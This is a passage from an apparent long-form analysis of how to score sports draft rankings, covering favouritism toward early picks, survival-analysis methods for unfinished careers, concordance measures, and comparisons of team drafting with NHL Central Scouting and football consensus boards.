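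How playing time is measured matters when comparing sports. A football team has to name one starter, so a slight preference between two equal players can decide who starts every game, while a basketball coach can split the minutes between them. This makes starts a sensitive measure of favouritism, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because Keefer's later study also found it in the number of plays.

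Draft order also complicates comparisons at the boundary between rounds because, without trades, the last pick of the first round belongs to one of the best teams and the next pick to the worst. A new player on a bad team has weaker competition and can get more playing time, which should make second-round picks look favoured. Keefer still found an advantage for first-round picks in football, which makes his result more convincing. In basketball, the same difference between teams may have hidden part of a first-round advantage, although Leeds and colleagues adjusted for each team's previous record.

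Pick numbers are also whole numbers, so players can't be arbitrarily close to the cutoff between rounds. The analyst must extend fitted lines to the cutoff from players picked several places away, and the estimate depends on the shape of those lines. Leeds and colleagues had only 98 players for their third-season comparison of the two rounds, even with a window of ten picks on each side.

On balance, the evidence supports a moderate early-career advantage that fades within a few years. It is strongest for football players' first season. In basketball, first-round status probably helps marginal players get onto a team and into games, but there is little sign that it gives established players more minutes.

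### What happens at pick 3

An effect at pick 32 is weak evidence of the effect at pick 3. According to Shaffer and Shaffer, the first pick in a recent football draft was due $48.8 million over four years, the tenth a little under 55 percent of that, and the 30th about 31 percent. Pay differs far more between picks at the top of the draft than between picks at the end of the first round. If teams give players undeserved playing time because of the money committed to them, the third pick could get much more of it than the 32nd, but if they do so because of the label "first-round pick", both could get the same amount.

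No cut-off near the top of the draft can show whether being picked earlier itself improves a career. Basketball's lottery randomises which team chooses first, but not which player that team takes, so it doesn't create two equally good players with different pick numbers. For the earliest picks, the best evidence is still the kind of adjustment made by Staw and Hoang and by Camerer and Weber, which depends on good performance statistics.

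### What favouritism does to a score

If the effect in Camerer and Weber's estimates fell evenly from 14 minutes per draft place in the second season to 2 in the fifth, it would total 32 minutes per place over those four seasons. A first pick would then play about 930 minutes more than an equally good 30th pick. Staw and Hoang's larger estimates would make the difference about 2,100 minutes, roughly two-thirds of what a heavily used player plays in a season.

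Career totals therefore exaggerate the accuracy of draft order, and also of any board that resembles it. Suppose draft order has a correlation of 0.4 with the careers players would have had under equal treatment. Suppose also that each standard deviation of draft position adds 0.2 standard deviations to a player's actual total. A ranking's measured correlation is then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r + 0.2s}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2 + 2(0.2)(0.4)}}$$

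where *r* is the ranking's correlation with careers under equal treatment and *s* is its correlation with draft order. For a board that resembles the draft order as closely as Leventhal's did, *s* is 0.67.

| Ranking | Correlation under equal treatment | Correlation with draft order | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Conventional board | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
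| Unconventional board | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Better conventional board | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The first three rankings are equally accurate, but the draft order appears best and the unconventional board worst. The last board is more accurate than the draft order but still scores lower. An analyst who disagrees with the teams is at a disadvantage when the score depends on how the teams then use their players.

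Career length has the same weakness, because a career ends when teams stop offering contracts, and their decisions can depend on things unrelated to ability. Hoang and Rascher (1999), in *The NBA, Exit Discrimination, and Career Earnings*, found that white basketball players in the 1980s had a 36 percent lower risk of being cut than comparable black players, which meant an expected career of 7.5 seasons instead of 5.5.

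### Can an analyst remove the effect?

Scoring players on performance per minute removes the direct benefit of extra minutes, but not any improvement that comes from playing. It also makes early picks look worse if coaches keep playing them when they would bench a late pick, as in the quarterback dispute. The evidence at the basketball cut-off is mixed. Leeds and colleagues found no jump in wins produced per 48 minutes among players who had passed the 500-minute filter. But Branson and colleagues found a gap in box plus-minus, which suggests that performance measures may still have the problem when nearly all players are included.

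Another approach is to count only what a player does after he changes teams, since his new team didn't draft him and so has no choice to defend. But teams hold on to early picks, so those who leave soon are often the disappointments. The new team may also have given up a good player or a pick to get him, which gives it its own reason to play him more than his performance warrants. Moving can also reduce playing time. In some of Leeds and colleagues' analyses, players on a new team got 5 to 8 percentage points less of the available time than players who performed equally well but had not moved.

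Later contracts don't solve the problem either, since Massey and Thaler found that a player's original pick still predicted his pay years afterwards. Minutes played under a later contract have a similar problem, because pay affects playing time. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a study in which, of two players who performed equally well, the better-paid one got slightly more playing time.

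That comparison could reflect qualities the statistics missed, but a sudden change in pay gives stronger evidence. New television contracts raised basketball's salary cap, and players who signed at the right time got far more money for reasons unrelated to their play. Keefer found in *Sunk costs in the NBA* that the increase in pay led to 1.93 more minutes a game, about the same effect as a one-standard-deviation improvement in productivity. *Performance Feedback Does Not Eliminate the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* reports that pay also affects the playing time of football defenders, even though their teams have plenty of information about how well they play.

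Adjusting statistically for opportunity can make a good ranking look worthless. If coaches gave out minutes purely on merit, comparing only players with equal minutes would remove most of the differences in ability that the ranking had correctly predicted. The analyst needs to remove only the undeserved minutes, which requires knowing how much a player would have played if he had been drafted later. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* warns that averages of observed outcomes generally can't answer such questions, because coaches may act on information that the researcher doesn't have.

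A more modest option is to subtract low and high estimates of the extra playing time due to favouritism and see whether the result changes. Suppose a first pick played 1,500 more minutes than a 30th pick from his second season to his fifth. He stays ahead if we subtract Camerer and Weber's estimate of 930 minutes but falls behind if we subtract Staw and Hoang's 2,100, so this pair is weak evidence for the draft order. An analyst can recalculate a board's concordance with each deduction and report both results beside the original. The estimates come from basketball drafts between 1980 and 1991, so they are only a rough guide for another league or a later period.

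## How should careers that are not yet over be scored?

An active player has no final career total. Luka Dončić had played eight NBA seasons by the summer of 2026, and no one knows how many more he will play. His career is right-censored, meaning the data end before the career does and give only its minimum length. Waiting for every career in a draft class to end can take two decades, so most analysts have to score some unfinished ones.

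### Which careers are unfinished

Many short careers are complete rather than censored. If a team releases a player after two seasons and no other team signs him, his complete career is two seasons long. The career of a player who retires injured is also complete. *Predictions Based on the Clustering of Heterogeneous Functions* (Page and Quintana, 2015) leaves out eight basketball players, including Yao Ming, whose careers injury or death cut short. That suits the paper's purpose of modeling how players' production usually develops. A test of a ranking should keep such players, because their totals are final and injury risk was part of what the ranker had to judge.

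A drafted player who has never appeared in the league can be given a final total of zero if the draft was long enough ago. For a hockey player drafted at 18 last summer, a total of zero is only provisional, because he may spend several years in junior and minor leagues before his debut. The analyst also needs a rule for players who have left the league but could return, such as treating a career as over after two full seasons without a game.

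### What totals to date get wrong

Career totals to date favour older draft classes. Suppose that in every class early picks play 60 games a season and late picks play 30. Ten years after the draft, an early pick has 600 games and a late pick has 300. Two years after the draft, they have 120 and 60. If an analyst pools an old class with a new one of the same size, the new early picks seem to have had worse careers than the old late picks. Even a perfect ranking would order only three in four pairs of early and late picks correctly.

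Comparing players only within their own draft class removes this problem, because they have all had the same amount of time since the draft. But their ranking can still change as their careers continue.

Excluding active players is usually worse, because the best players last longest. Page and Quintana's data covered 408 basketball players drafted from 1992 to 2004, 145 of whom were still playing after the 2009–10 season. One was Ray Allen, who had already played more than 1,000 games. A study limited to finished careers would have left him out and kept the players who failed quickly.

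In tennis, including unfinished careers distorts the results most for top players, the ones a draft ranking most needs to get right. Zappalà, Sousa and colleagues (2024), in *Early Career Wins and Tournament Prestige Characterize Tennis Players' Trajectories*, studied when players reach their peak, using 2,262 whose careers began and ended within the data. Adding active players changed the pattern only for top players, probably because their careers last longer.

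### Fixed windows

The simplest remedy is a fixed window, which scores every player over the same number of years. Massey and Thaler used a football player's first five years. Drafted players typically sign for four or five years, so this roughly covers the period when the drafting team benefits from its choice. Schuckers and Argeris used seven seasons in hockey, because teams generally keep the rights to their picks for at least that long. A labour dispute wiped out the 2004–05 season, which fell within every player's window, so they counted eight calendar years to get seven seasons.

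The window can start at the draft or at a player's debut. Schulte and colleagues counted games in the first seven years of a player's NHL career. For a player drafted at 18 who debuts at 22, that window ends at age 29, rather than at 25 as it would if it started at the draft. Starting at the debut penalizes slow developers less, but it leaves out the years their teams spent waiting for them.

A window also excludes recent classes. As of December 2026, a seven-season window includes only hockey players drafted in 2019 or earlier, and a five-season window includes only football players drafted in 2021 or earlier. But the results are final once the window closes. For Dončić and Deandre Ayton, a seven-season window closed in 2025.

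A short scoring window undervalues late developers most. Brahme and Franks (2026) found in *Concave Processes for Multi-Task Career Trajectories* that the basketball player Steve Nash did not peak until his early thirties. Phoenix drafted him in 1996, when he was 22, so a seven-season window ends before his best years. Brahme and Franks also found that blocks and offensive rebounds, which depend on athleticism, peak in a player's early twenties, while shooting peaks in the mid-twenties or later. A player drafted at 19 is only 24 when a five-year window ends, so that window favours rankings that put athletic young players ahead of young shooters.

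Long careers lose too, because a window gives no credit for anything after it closes. Suppose one player appears in 50 games a season for five seasons and then leaves the league. Another plays no games for three seasons and then 70 a season:

| Window | Early starter | Late developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seasons | 250 games | 140 games |
| 7 seasons | 250 games | 280 games |
| 10 seasons | 250 games | 490 games |

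An analyst can test whether a result depends on the window by scoring the same set of draft classes, all at least ten years old, over three, five, seven and ten years. If the three-year score also included more recent classes, a difference between it and the ten-year score could come from the players instead of the window. If one board beats another over five years but loses over ten, the report should include both results.

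### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses the unfinished careers as well. Take five players from an old hockey draft, whom a board ranked 1 to 5. They reached the NHL at different ages, and two are still playing:

| Player | Board rank | Years in the league | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 6 | Active |
| K | 2 | 2 | Ended |
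| L | 3 | 9 | Ended |
| M | 4 | 4 | Active |
| N | 5 | 3 | Ended |

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the chance that a career lasts longer than *t* years. It multiplies together the shares of players who continued each time someone left:

$$S(t) = \prod_{s \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_s}{n_s}\right)$$

Here *d<sub>s</sub>* is the number of players whose careers ended at *s* years, and *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number who had lasted that long and were still under observation.

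K left after two years, when all five were under observation, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 0.80. N left after three years, when four remained, so it falls to 0.80 × 3/4, or 0.60. M and J are still in the league, so they drop out of the count at four and six years without lowering the curve. L was the only player still under observation when he left after nine years, so the curve falls to zero.

The area under the curve is the estimated average career, 6.4 years. Treating the active careers as finished gives 4.8 years, and dropping them gives 4.7. But the end of this curve depends on L alone, and J may well play for more than nine years. A restricted mean avoids this problem by stopping at a chosen year. Over their first six years, these players average an estimated 4.6 years in the league.

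An analyst can evaluate a ranking by comparing a curve for the top of the board with a curve for the rest. Each curve is accurate only if the players who leave the count early are typical of those who lasted as long as they did.

### Cox regression on draft position

Comparing two curves reduces a ranking to two groups. Cox regression uses every rank. It models the hazard, the risk that a player who has lasted until year *t* then leaves:

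$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here *x* is the player's rank or pick number, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is a baseline risk that can take any shape over time. If β is 0.01, a player picked 30 places later has about 1.35 times the risk (*e*<sup>0.3</sup>) in every year.

At each exit, the analyst calculates how likely it was that this player would be the one to leave, out of everyone still under observation. When K left, that probability was

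$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{2\beta}+e^{3\beta}+e^{4\beta}+e^{5\beta}}$$

The estimate of β is the value that makes the actual sequence of exits most likely. For the five players it is 0.19, so each place lower on the board raises the yearly risk of leaving by about 21 percent. But with only three exits, the margin of error runs from a 56 percent decrease in that risk to more than a tripling.

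The model assumes that the ratio between two players' risks stays the same throughout their careers. Draft position probably violates this, since teams seem to be most patient with early picks in the first few seasons. The model also gives the step from pick 1 to pick 10 the same effect as the step from 51 to 60, although using the logarithm of the pick number would fix that.

### What duration studies have found

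In *Exit Discrimination in Major League Baseball*, Groothuis and Hill followed 3,185 players from 1990 to 2004. Among hitters, the yearly risk of leaving the league fell for about the first seven years and then rose. Weak players leave early, and those who remain decline with age.

*Exit Discrimination in the NFL* (Ducking, Groothuis and Hill, 2013) uses a Weibull model, which can't reproduce this bathtub shape because the risk can only rise throughout a career or only fall. It also uses a more flexible season-by-season model as a check.

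Ducking and colleagues left out players who were already in the league when their data began, so their data, which cover 2000 to 2008, contain no career longer than nine seasons. Using only the players already active would instead overrepresent long careers, since players with short careers are less likely to be in the league on any given date. In baseball, Groothuis and Hill combined newcomers with 690 players who were already active in 1990 and had an average of six years' experience.

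The calculation includes only the seasons in which the data could have recorded a veteran leaving. If a player has seven years' experience when the data begin and plays three more, only his eighth, ninth and tenth years count. His first seven can't be used to estimate the risk of leaving early, because he would not be in the data if he had left. Suppose 100 rookies enter during the study and 40 leave after one season. The first-year risk is 40 percent. Adding the first seasons of 100 veterans, all of whom must have survived them, would cut the estimate to 20 percent. Anyone who scores old draft boards with a database that starts years after the draft risks the same error.

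*Exit Discrimination in the NBA* (Groothuis and Hill, 2015) applied this method to 10,787 player-seasons from 1989 to 2013. Players who scored more, took more rebounds and appeared in more games were less likely to leave the league. Draft number had no significant effect once the model included performance. Like the basketball regression that included college statistics, this model measures only what draft number adds to performance as a predictor, so an analyst scoring a ranking should leave later performance out of the model.

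In *Exit Discrimination in the NBA*, Groothuis and Hill (2004) found no racial difference in career length in data from 1989 to 1999, whereas Hoang and Rascher found longer careers for white players in the 1980s. Groothuis and Hill included players who were already active when their data began and adjusted for height, but they also studied later years, so the different result could come from their method or from changes in the league.

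### Harrell's concordance

Concordance, the share of comparable pairs in the right order, extends easily to unfinished careers. The version that Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1982 counts a pair only if the player with the shorter recorded career has finished. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, give a formula that, for a ranking, becomes

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \Delta_i\, I(T_i < T_j)\, I(R_j < R_i)}{\sum_{i,j} \Delta_i\, I(T_i < T_j)}$$

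Here *T* is a player's recorded career length, *R* is his rank, and Δ is 1 if his career has ended and 0 if it hasn't. *I* is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

K had the shortest career of the five, so all four of his pairs count. The board was right to rank J above him and wrong to rank him above L, M and N. N had the next shortest career, and the board was right to rank J, L and M above him. The board therefore got four of the seven pairs right, for a score of 0.571. The pairs among J, L and M don't count, because J or M could still finish with the longest career of the three.

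| Treatment of J and M | Pairs counted | Right | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's method | 7 | 4 | 0.571 |
| Active careers treated as finished | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Active players dropped | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| First four years of every career | 7 | 4 | 0.571 |

Treating the active careers as finished means guessing the results of the missing pairs. The board is counted as wrong for ranking J above L and right about the other two pairs, but J may still outlast L. When all five careers are over, the score could be from 0.40 to 0.70.

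The four-year window gives the same result as Harrell's method here because J, L and M all reach four years and tie. In general, Harrell's method can use more of the data, since it also counts pairs in which the shorter career ended after the window closed.

Careers measured in whole seasons produce many ties, so the scoring needs a stated rule for them. If N had played four years instead of three, his recorded career would be as long as M's, but M is still playing and will presumably last longer. The index would be 0.571 if the software counts this pair and 0.50 if it leaves the pair out. Sierra and colleagues found that programs that nominally compute the same index differ on such points, and that their documentation often omits the details.

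### Why the score depends on when the data end

The pairs that Harrell's method can count are an unrepresentative sample of all pairs, because short careers are more likely than long ones to have ended by the time of the analysis.

Suppose a board is good at spotting players who will fail quickly but poor at telling a six-year career from a twelve-year one. It orders 80 percent of pairs of players correctly when the shorter career ends within five years, and 55 percent when it ends later. If the two groups of pairs are equally large, concordance will be 0.675 once every career is over. It will be 0.72 with data on only half of the later pairs, and 0.80 if the data stop after five years, so this board looks more accurate the earlier it is scored.

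Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On the C-Statistics for Evaluating Overall Adequacy of Risk Prediction Procedures*, correct for this by giving more weight to the pairs that were likely to be missing. They multiply each pair by

$$\frac{1}{\hat G(T_i)^2}$$

where *Ĝ*(*T<sub>i</sub>*) is the estimated chance that the data follow a player for longer than *T<sub>i</sub>*, the length of the shorter career. The square is there because both players have to be under observation for that long. If the data follow 71 percent of players long enough, the analyst sees about half of the pairs, so each one counts double. In the example, this brings 0.72 back to 0.675.

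Weighting cannot recover pairs that no one could have observed. Uno and colleagues therefore set a horizon and count only pairs in which the shorter career ended before it. They tested the method on 3,087 people in a long-running heart study, most followed for 10 to 13 years. With horizons of 8, 10 and 12 years, the results were very close to Harrell's 0.75. At 14 years, the margin of error was much larger. The correction can therefore be small in practice, and the horizon should be short enough that a good share of players have had time to reach it.

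For the five hockey players, Uno's method also gives 0.571 with a four-year horizon. Both J and M were observed for at least four years, so every counted pair has the same weight.

### When the reason for leaving matters

These methods assume that a player whose record is cut off mid-career is typical of players who lasted at least that long. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of cutoff, or censoring. Censoring is random if it is unrelated to how long a career will last, independent if it is unrelated within groups the analyst can identify, and dependent if some unrecorded factor affects both the censoring and the length of the career.

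Ending the data on the same date for all players is usually harmless within a draft class. Across classes, it can bias the results if recent classes are better or worse than older ones, because the unfinished careers are those of recent players. Estimating *Ĝ* separately for each class, or comparing players only within a class, avoids this bias.

Players who leave by choice are harder to score. *Career Duration in the NHL* (Depken, Ducking and Groothuis, 2016) discusses European and Russian players who leave the league voluntarily. In basketball, Groothuis and Hill (2015) found that foreign-born players who had not attended an American college left sooner than others with similar statistics. They reported a 70 percent higher risk of leaving, although their coefficients imply that the odds were 82 to 97 percent higher. Discrimination could explain the gap, but so could players going home to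 finish their careers.

How to score a player who leaves the NHL for another league depends on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is time spent in the NHL, a Russian who goes home at 27 has a finished career. If it is how long he was good enough to play there, his career is censored, and his leaving is probably related to how much longer he could have played. He may have left because his role was shrinking, or because he was good enough to earn a high salary at home.

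All the common versions of concordance are biased when censoring is dependent, according to Lillelund and colleagues. Researchers can't determine from the data how strong the dependence is, because no one observes both when a player left for Europe and when the NHL would have dropped him. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) recommends repeating the evaluation under different assumptions to see whether the conclusions agree. A draft study could assume first that the players who left would have been dropped at once, and then that they would have lasted as long as the league's best.

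### Why value is harder than length

The value of an unfinished career can fall. An active player with 11 wins above replacement is ahead of a retired player with 10, but two more seasons at −1 each would put him behind. Harrell's rule for deciding which pairs are settled therefore works for career length, which can only grow, but not for career value.

A player's career total of games can't fall, but survival methods still fail if an analyst measures careers in games instead of years. Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues (1999) explain why in *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs*, using patients' medical bills. Suppose basketball regulars play 80 games a season and substitutes play 20. Many players whose unfinished careers stand at 60 games are substitutes, who will end with low totals. An analyst who fits a Kaplan–Meier curve to games treats them as typical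 of everyone who passes 60 games, including the regulars, and so overestimates how many games players will accumulate.

Etzioni and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients, half costing $1 a month and half $10. The Kaplan–Meier curve was accurate for survival time but much too high for costs. When the monthly costs were $1 and $2 instead, the error was slight. In another simulation, two groups had the same distribution of total costs, so their relative risk should have been 1.0, but Cox regression gave an average estimate of 1.2. Lin (2000) notes that the problem arises even if observation stops purely at random.

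The remedy is to estimate survival and value separately, season by season:

$$\text{average value through season } L = \sum_{i=1}^{L} S_i\,v_i$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated chance that a player is still playing in season *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the average value that season among players who are. If top-ten picks have a 100, 90 and 80 percent chance of playing in their first, second and third seasons, and average 1, 2 and 3 wins when they do, the total is 1 + 1.8 + 2.4, or 5.2 wins. The method works with seasons of negative value and uses every season that active players have completed. The total is a restricted mean of career value instead of career length. It suits an expected value curve or a comparison of tiers, but it doesn't score the order of individual players.

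Weighting can correct for unfinished careers. *Survival prediction models* describes the rule for a fixed horizon. If a player's career ended before the horizon, or the data follow him all the way to it, his weight is one divided by the probability of being followed that long. A player who is still active when his data stop before the horizon gets a weight of zero. For example, if the horizon is seven seasons and the data follow half of the players for that long, a player with a complete seven-season record has a weight of 2. If 90 percent of players have at least two seasons of data, a player whose career ended after two seasons has a weight of 1.11. Without the weights, short careers would be overrepresented, because the data for recent draft classes include complete short careers but no complete long ones. For a pair of players, the analyst multiplies the two weights.

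### Projecting the rest of a career

A projection estimates the missing seasons from the careers of similar players. Brahme and Franks built a model from 17 measures of performance and playing time for about 2,300 basketball players between 1997 and 2026. It jointly estimates how a player's performance will develop and his risk of leaving the league. The model has to estimate both together because players who leave early differ from those who stay, and the most common career lasts a single season.

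The result is a range for each player. Brahme and Franks tested their 95 percent ranges by hiding the last seasons of players' careers. The ranges contained the actual figures 90.7 percent of the time, so they missed nearly twice as often as they should have. The researchers suggest this is partly because they fixed some of the model's settings instead of allowing for uncertainty about them.

A score based on projections should be reported with its uncertainty. Suppose a model gives J a 40 percent chance of outlasting L and a 55 percent chance of outlasting M, and gives L a 60 percent chance of outlasting M. With four pairs already known to be right, the expected number of right pairs is 4 + 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.60, or 5.55 out of ten, for a concordance of 0.555. The final score could still be as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.70. With a whole draft class, the analyst can simulate the remaining careers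 many times, score the board each time and report the spread.

Many projections also use draft position, which is a problem when they are used to score rankings. Page and Quintana used draft order to estimate how long active players would last, and from that their total games. Brahme and Franks include draft position, height and playing position in their starting estimate for each player. This improves the forecast, especially for young players with little data. But suppose the 3rd and 40th picks have identical first seasons and the model projects a longer career for the 3rd pick because of where he was drafted. Scoring the draft order against that projection would give it credit for a difference that no one has yet observed. A projection used to score rankings should therefore leave out both draft position and the rankings themselves.

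## Can anyone rank prospects better than the teams do, and how many drafts would show it?

No outsider has clearly beaten the teams at ranking prospects. Hockey teams did better than the free list their league publishes. In football, a consensus board did much worse than the teams over the first 18 picks but roughly matched them over the first three rounds as a whole. A statistical model did beat the draft order in hockey, but it was trained on careers that no team could have seen at the time. Most of these comparisons cover four to six drafts, which is often too few to distinguish a good ranking from a lucky one.

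### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison of two rankings must cover the same players in the same years. *Ranking the Rankers* (OmriOhMy!, 2022) compared five writers' big boards with the basketball draft order from 2016 to 2021, measuring how well each correlated with an estimate of the wins each player contributed. The draft order had the highest correlation, 0.27, and the writers ranged from 0.15 to 0.25. But 2018 was an unusually predictable year, in which one board reached 0.62. Jonathan Tjarks published boards only from 2017 to 2019 and John Hollinger only in 2020 and 2021, so only Tjarks benefited from the predictable year. It would be fairer to compare each writer with the draft order in the years he published boards.

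The lists also need dates. *The consensus board discord* (2026) describes how the football player Treydan Stukes rose from about 100th on consensus boards in late March to about 60th just before the draft, though the only new information about him was hints that teams rated him highly. He was drafted 38th. An analyst who uses the later board is partly testing the teams' own opinion. Fisher and Montague handled this in basketball by using each author's last mock draft from the final 30 days before the draft. When they tracked the combined forecast through a season, they used only lists from the previous ten days.

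Even a late consensus board can be out of date, because it averages lists that may be two months old. A week before the 2026 draft, news came out that Jermod McCoy might have a degenerative knee condition, but he dropped only a few places on the board. Consensus boards also differ from one another. In 2023, three of them ranked Quentin Johnston 13th, 20th and 26th. The Chargers took him 21st, which made him a bargain, a fair pick or an overreach depending on the board.

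Teams can read the public boards before they draft. Mike Potts, the Cincinnati Bengals' general manager, has described using consensus boards to check his team's own. Teams can combine what they learn from public boards with their own medical reports and interviews, so they should rank prospects more accurately, and matching their accuracy is a good result for a public board.

The groups of players to compare, like the outcome, need to be chosen in advance. *The consensus board discord* uses the careers of first-round picks from 2016 to 2023 to recommend following the consensus for picks 1 to 9, a team's own convictions for 10 to 20, and players who have fallen for 20 to 32. Those eight drafts contain only 72 players in the top nine picks, and the article divides them into five types. There are so many ways to draw the boundaries that some pattern like this would probably appear by luck,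 so the advice needs to be tested on later drafts.

Statistical models also need to be tested on players who weren't used to fit them, because a model can fit past players closely and still forecast new ones badly. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* points out that a 2011 basketball study by Berri and colleagues reported regressions on past drafts without this test.

### Hockey teams against Central Scouting

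The NHL's Central Scouting Service, founded in 1975, has nearly 30 scouts, more than any team employs. Schuckers and Argeris used its rankings as a benchmark, much as an investor might judge paid advice against a stock market index. A team that can't draft better than those rankings could save the cost of its own scouts.

Central Scouting publishes four lists, which separate skaters from goalies and North Americans from Europeans. To merge them, Schuckers and Argeris used the analyst Iain Fyffe's method, which multiplies each player's rank by a factor based on past drafts. Schulte and colleagues give the factors as 1.35 for North American players and 6.27 for Europeans, so the 20th North American skater becomes 27th and the fifth European becomes 31st. The factors reflect how many players of each kind teams usually draft, so the merged list contains a little of the teams' judgement.

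Schuckers and Argeris's check on how often teams took the best player still available at a position also covered Central Scouting's list. It counted players who came within half a standard deviation of the best as well:

| Outcome | Best player: Central Scouting | Best player: teams | Near the best: Central Scouting | Near the best: teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice time | 14% | 20% | 19% | 32% |
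| Games played | 4% | 11% | 17% | 30% |
| Goals versus threshold | 4% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

Averaged over the three outcomes, teams chose the best player left at a position about 14 percent of the time and Central Scouting about 8 percent. The gap is more informative than the percentages themselves, which mean little because the last goalie in a draft is automatically the best one left. Luck would rarely produce a gap of six or seven points in 1,049 independent picks, but these picks are far from independent, because one overlooked star makes every earlier choice at his position wrong. Schuckers and Argeris call the teams "not substantially better" at finding the very best player but markedly better at coming close.

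They then plotted average careers against position on each list. At the top, Central Scouting's free list did about as well as the teams' scouts. Teams were ahead from about the 40th place to the 100th, and Central Scouting was ahead over the last 35 places. Schuckers and Argeris suggest this last result may be because teams take more risks late in the draft.

Central Scouting's apparent success in the last 35 places of its list probably comes from players it had left out. Both lists contain the same players, so better careers at the bottom of one list mean that it put good players too low. Schuckers and Argeris placed every drafted player whom Central Scouting had not ranked at the end of its list. According to Nandakumar, Central Scouting had ranked roughly 83 percent of the players drafted in the 2010s. If the share was similar in these earlier drafts, about 36 of each year's 210 players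 were unranked, which is close to the 35 places at the end of the list.

### What the extra scouting is worth

The main analysis uses the players the two lists rank differently, since only they can show which list is better. For each player, the rank differential Δ is his pick number minus his Central Scouting rank. Calgary took Rico Fata sixth in 1998 and Central Scouting had him 13th, so his Δ is −7. Schuckers and Argeris compared each player's career with the average for his Central Scouting rank, then fitted a smooth curve *f*(Δ) to the differences. If teams know something Central Scouting doesn't, players picked earlier than their Central Scouting rank should do better than that average, and players picked later should do worse. The curves for all three outcomes showed this pattern.

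The average gain per pick, with the signs set so that a gain is positive, is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\Delta_i<0} f(\Delta_i)\;-\sum_{\Delta_i>0} f(\Delta_i)\right]$$

where *N* is the number of picks. Suppose players whom teams take 20 places early beat expectations by 10 games, and players who fall 20 places miss by 8. With one of each, the gain is 18/2, or 9 games per pick.

Schuckers and Argeris multiplied the gain by seven picks a year and valued it at $29,300 per game or about $330,000 per goal. They estimated that it was worth $1.7 million a year per team based on ice time, $2.5 million based on games played and $5.3 million based on goals versus threshold. Their summary gives the range as $1.7 to $5.2 million, and an earlier version gives the lower end as $1.8 million. The $2.5 million estimate is equivalent to about 85 games a year, or 12 per pick. The average draftee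 played 69, so this would be a considerable advantage.

The highest estimate is the least believable. It gives players who never reached the NHL a score of −30, which at Schuckers and Argeris's price per goal implies that each of them cost his team about $10 million.

The lowest estimate of the gains from scouting may not cover its cost. One small-market team put its annual scouting budget at about $2 million, and Phoenix reported spending $1.4 million in 2009. Schuckers and Argeris estimate that all 30 teams together gain between $51 million and $159 million, and they think the teams' combined scouting budgets are unlikely to come close even to the lower figure. But 30 teams spending $2 million each would spend $60 million.

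A more basic problem with that total is that the data contain only drafted players, and both lists rank the same 1,049. If every team had followed Central Scouting, the league would have ended up with the same players and the same total value, divided differently among the teams. The estimate makes more sense as the value a single team might lose by relying on the free list while its 29 rivals kept scouting.

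The teams also had Central Scouting's rankings to work from. Serge Savard, who won two championships as Montreal's general manager, said that his scouts adjusted their lists toward its first-round rankings for fear of looking bad. One scout who ignored Central Scouting had Luc Robitaille, a future star, in the first round, when none of his colleagues had him in the first five rounds. The study therefore measures what teams add to Central Scouting's rankings, not how well they would do without them.

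### Does the sample favour the teams?

Placing unranked players last could give the teams a lead even if the two lists are equally good on the players both ranked. If 17 percent of draftees are unranked, about 28 percent of all pairs match a ranked player with an unranked one. Suppose both lists correctly order 65 percent of the pairs of ranked players, and the unranked players are as good as the rest, so that putting them last is right only half the time. If the teams also get 65 percent of the mixed pairs right, they will lead by about 4 points in concordance.

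The true effect was probably smaller, because players whom outside scouts overlook are usually worse than average. Over the Cap, a football contract site, found that drafted players missing from the consensus board later earned about as much as sixth-round picks, so placing such players near the bottom is roughly right. A missing name is also a real fault for a team considering whether to rely on Central Scouting. Researchers should run the analysis once with unranked players last and once without them.

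Leaving out undrafted players usually lowers the scores of both the outside list and the draft order, but not equally. Suppose that everything follows a normal distribution, and that teams draft the top part of their own ranking. Among drafted players, an outside list's correlation with careers becomes

$$r_L' = \frac{r_L - k\,c\,r_T}{\sqrt{(1-kc^2)(1-kr_T^2)}}$$

where *r<sub>L</sub>* and *r<sub>T</sub>* are the correlations of the list and the teams' ranking with careers among all prospects, and *c* is the correlation between the two rankings. The share of the teams' original variance that disappears when only drafted players remain is *k*. It is 0.83 if teams take the top tenth of prospects, which gives these results:

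| Correlation between the rankings | All prospects: teams | All prospects: list | Drafted only: teams | Drafted only: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

When the teams' ranking and the outside list are equally accurate among all prospects, the outside list looks more accurate among drafted players, because the draft narrows the range of the teams' ranking more. This holds for any values of *c* and *k* in the formula. So using only drafted players is unlikely to have created the hockey teams' lead over Central Scouting, though it may have enlarged a real lead, as in the second row.

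### The football consensus board

Arif Hasan, a football writer, has compiled a consensus board every year since 2014. PFF's *Can the Consensus Big Board really predict the 2021 NFL Draft?* compared his boards for 2014 to 2019 with the draft, adding up the wins above replacement (WAR) of the top players on each list. The teams' first 18 picks produced about 32 percent more WAR than the board's top 18. The board's total soon caught up and stayed roughly level until the end of the third round. The totals were level again at about pick 114, and the teams took a lasting lead at pick 135.

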